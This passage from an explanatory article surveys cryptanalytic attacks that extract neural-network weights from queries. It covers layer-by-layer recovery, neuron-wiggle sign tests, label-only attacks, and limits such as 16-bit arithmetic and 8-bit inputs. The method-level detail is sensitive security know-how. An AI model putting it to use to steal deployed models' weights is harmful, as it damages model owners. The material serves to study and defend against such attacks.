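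### How precise, and how large?

The table shows some of the networks that Carlini and colleagues extracted. The first column gives the number of inputs, the neurons in each hidden layer and the single output.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784–32–1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | $1.4 \times 10^{-9}$ |
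| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The first attack by Carlini's team used about as many queries as Roberts's team used noise inputs for each dataset. It recovered every weight to within a billionth, whereas Roberts's MNIST copy matched the original network on roughly 96% of digits. But the network Roberts's team copied had three hidden layers and 48 times as many parameters as the one in Carlini's first attack. Carlini's team extracted the 100,480-parameter network, which recognised MNIST digits, in less than an hour.

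For deeper networks, the attacker recovers one layer at a time. Once the first layer is known, its outputs can be calculated for any input, and the next layer becomes the new first layer. Several things then get harder:

- A switching point may belong to any layer. The attacker runs the recovery at many points and keeps the directions that turn up repeatedly, because points from other layers give inconsistent results.
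- The attacker can no longer change one input to the layer at a time. About half of the neurons in the layer before are off at any given point, so each point reveals only some of the weights, and the attacker has to combine several partial answers.
- Errors grow. An error of $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second and could ruin the third. Carlini's team fixed this by predicting switching points from the recovered layer, searching for the true ones nearby, and solving again with the corrected positions.

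The signs were the main obstacle. If the layers shrink enough from input to output, the attacker can test each neuron separately, as in the two-neuron example. Otherwise, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in a layer, about a million for 20 neurons and $10^{77}$ for 256.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a test they call a neuron wiggle. At a switching point, the attacker makes a small change to the input that affects the target neuron much more than the others, then makes the opposite change. The output should change more on the side where the neuron is active. The test is wrong at some points, so the team combined evidence from 200 points per neuron. They found the signs in a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

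That network had about 1.2 million weights, roughly as many as Roberts's victim, but Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the experiment assumed the attacker already had the size of every weight. In practice, the earlier method for finding those sizes stopped working around the third hidden layer.

Liu's team found that the problem arose because attackers had mistaken switching points in deeper layers for ones in the target layer, and because they often had too few independent equations. Suppose that at a switching point, only three neurons are active in one layer and five in the next. Near that point, the five neurons' values can vary in only three independent directions, which gives three equations for five weights.

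After fixing both problems, Liu and colleagues extracted networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.04% of the victim's on 73% of the input space. Each hidden layer had only eight neurons, though, so the MNIST version had fewer than 7,000 weights.

### Labels, low precision and other limits

These attacks assume that the victim returns its raw output in 64-bit arithmetic and accepts any input. An attacker who sees only the label can't measure slopes, but the boundary between two labels still bends where a neuron switches. If the label in the example changes when $f$ passes 1.5, the boundary is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0.8$ on one side of (0.4, 0.4) and $7x_1 + x_2 = 3.2$ on the other. By finding the bend, the attacker learns the direction of each line but not how steeply the output rises across it, so they have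 to combine several bends to recover a neuron.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presents a label-only attack that, according to the title, runs in polynomial time. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes whether such attacks are that efficient. Liu and colleagues note that the 2024 attack reached the fourth layer of one network, but that this layer was too narrow to pose the usual difficulties.

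Other researchers have been relaxing the remaining assumptions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers neurons that multiply negative inputs by a learned slope. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) covers attackers who don't know the architecture, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) covers a component of transformers, but separately from the rest of the model.

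Neurons in deep layers are still hard to recover in late 2026. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, gave their attack access to the victim's gradients, hidden activations and parameters. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest test network, it recovered none of the ReLU neurons in eight attempts, probably because a ReLU neuron that is off blocks every signal that reaches it. With Leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of each negative value through, the attack recovered 51 to 57 neurons.

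Low precision may protect ordinary services even more. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that existing query attacks don't apply to its larger convolutional victims, which compute in 16 bits. Around an output of 1.5, 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so a change of a millionth doesn't show up. The attacker would have to take much larger steps, which in a wide network would cross many switching points at once. Image services also restrict the inputs, since standard 8-bit pixels can change only in steps of 1/255, far too coarse to place a query next to a chosen switching point.
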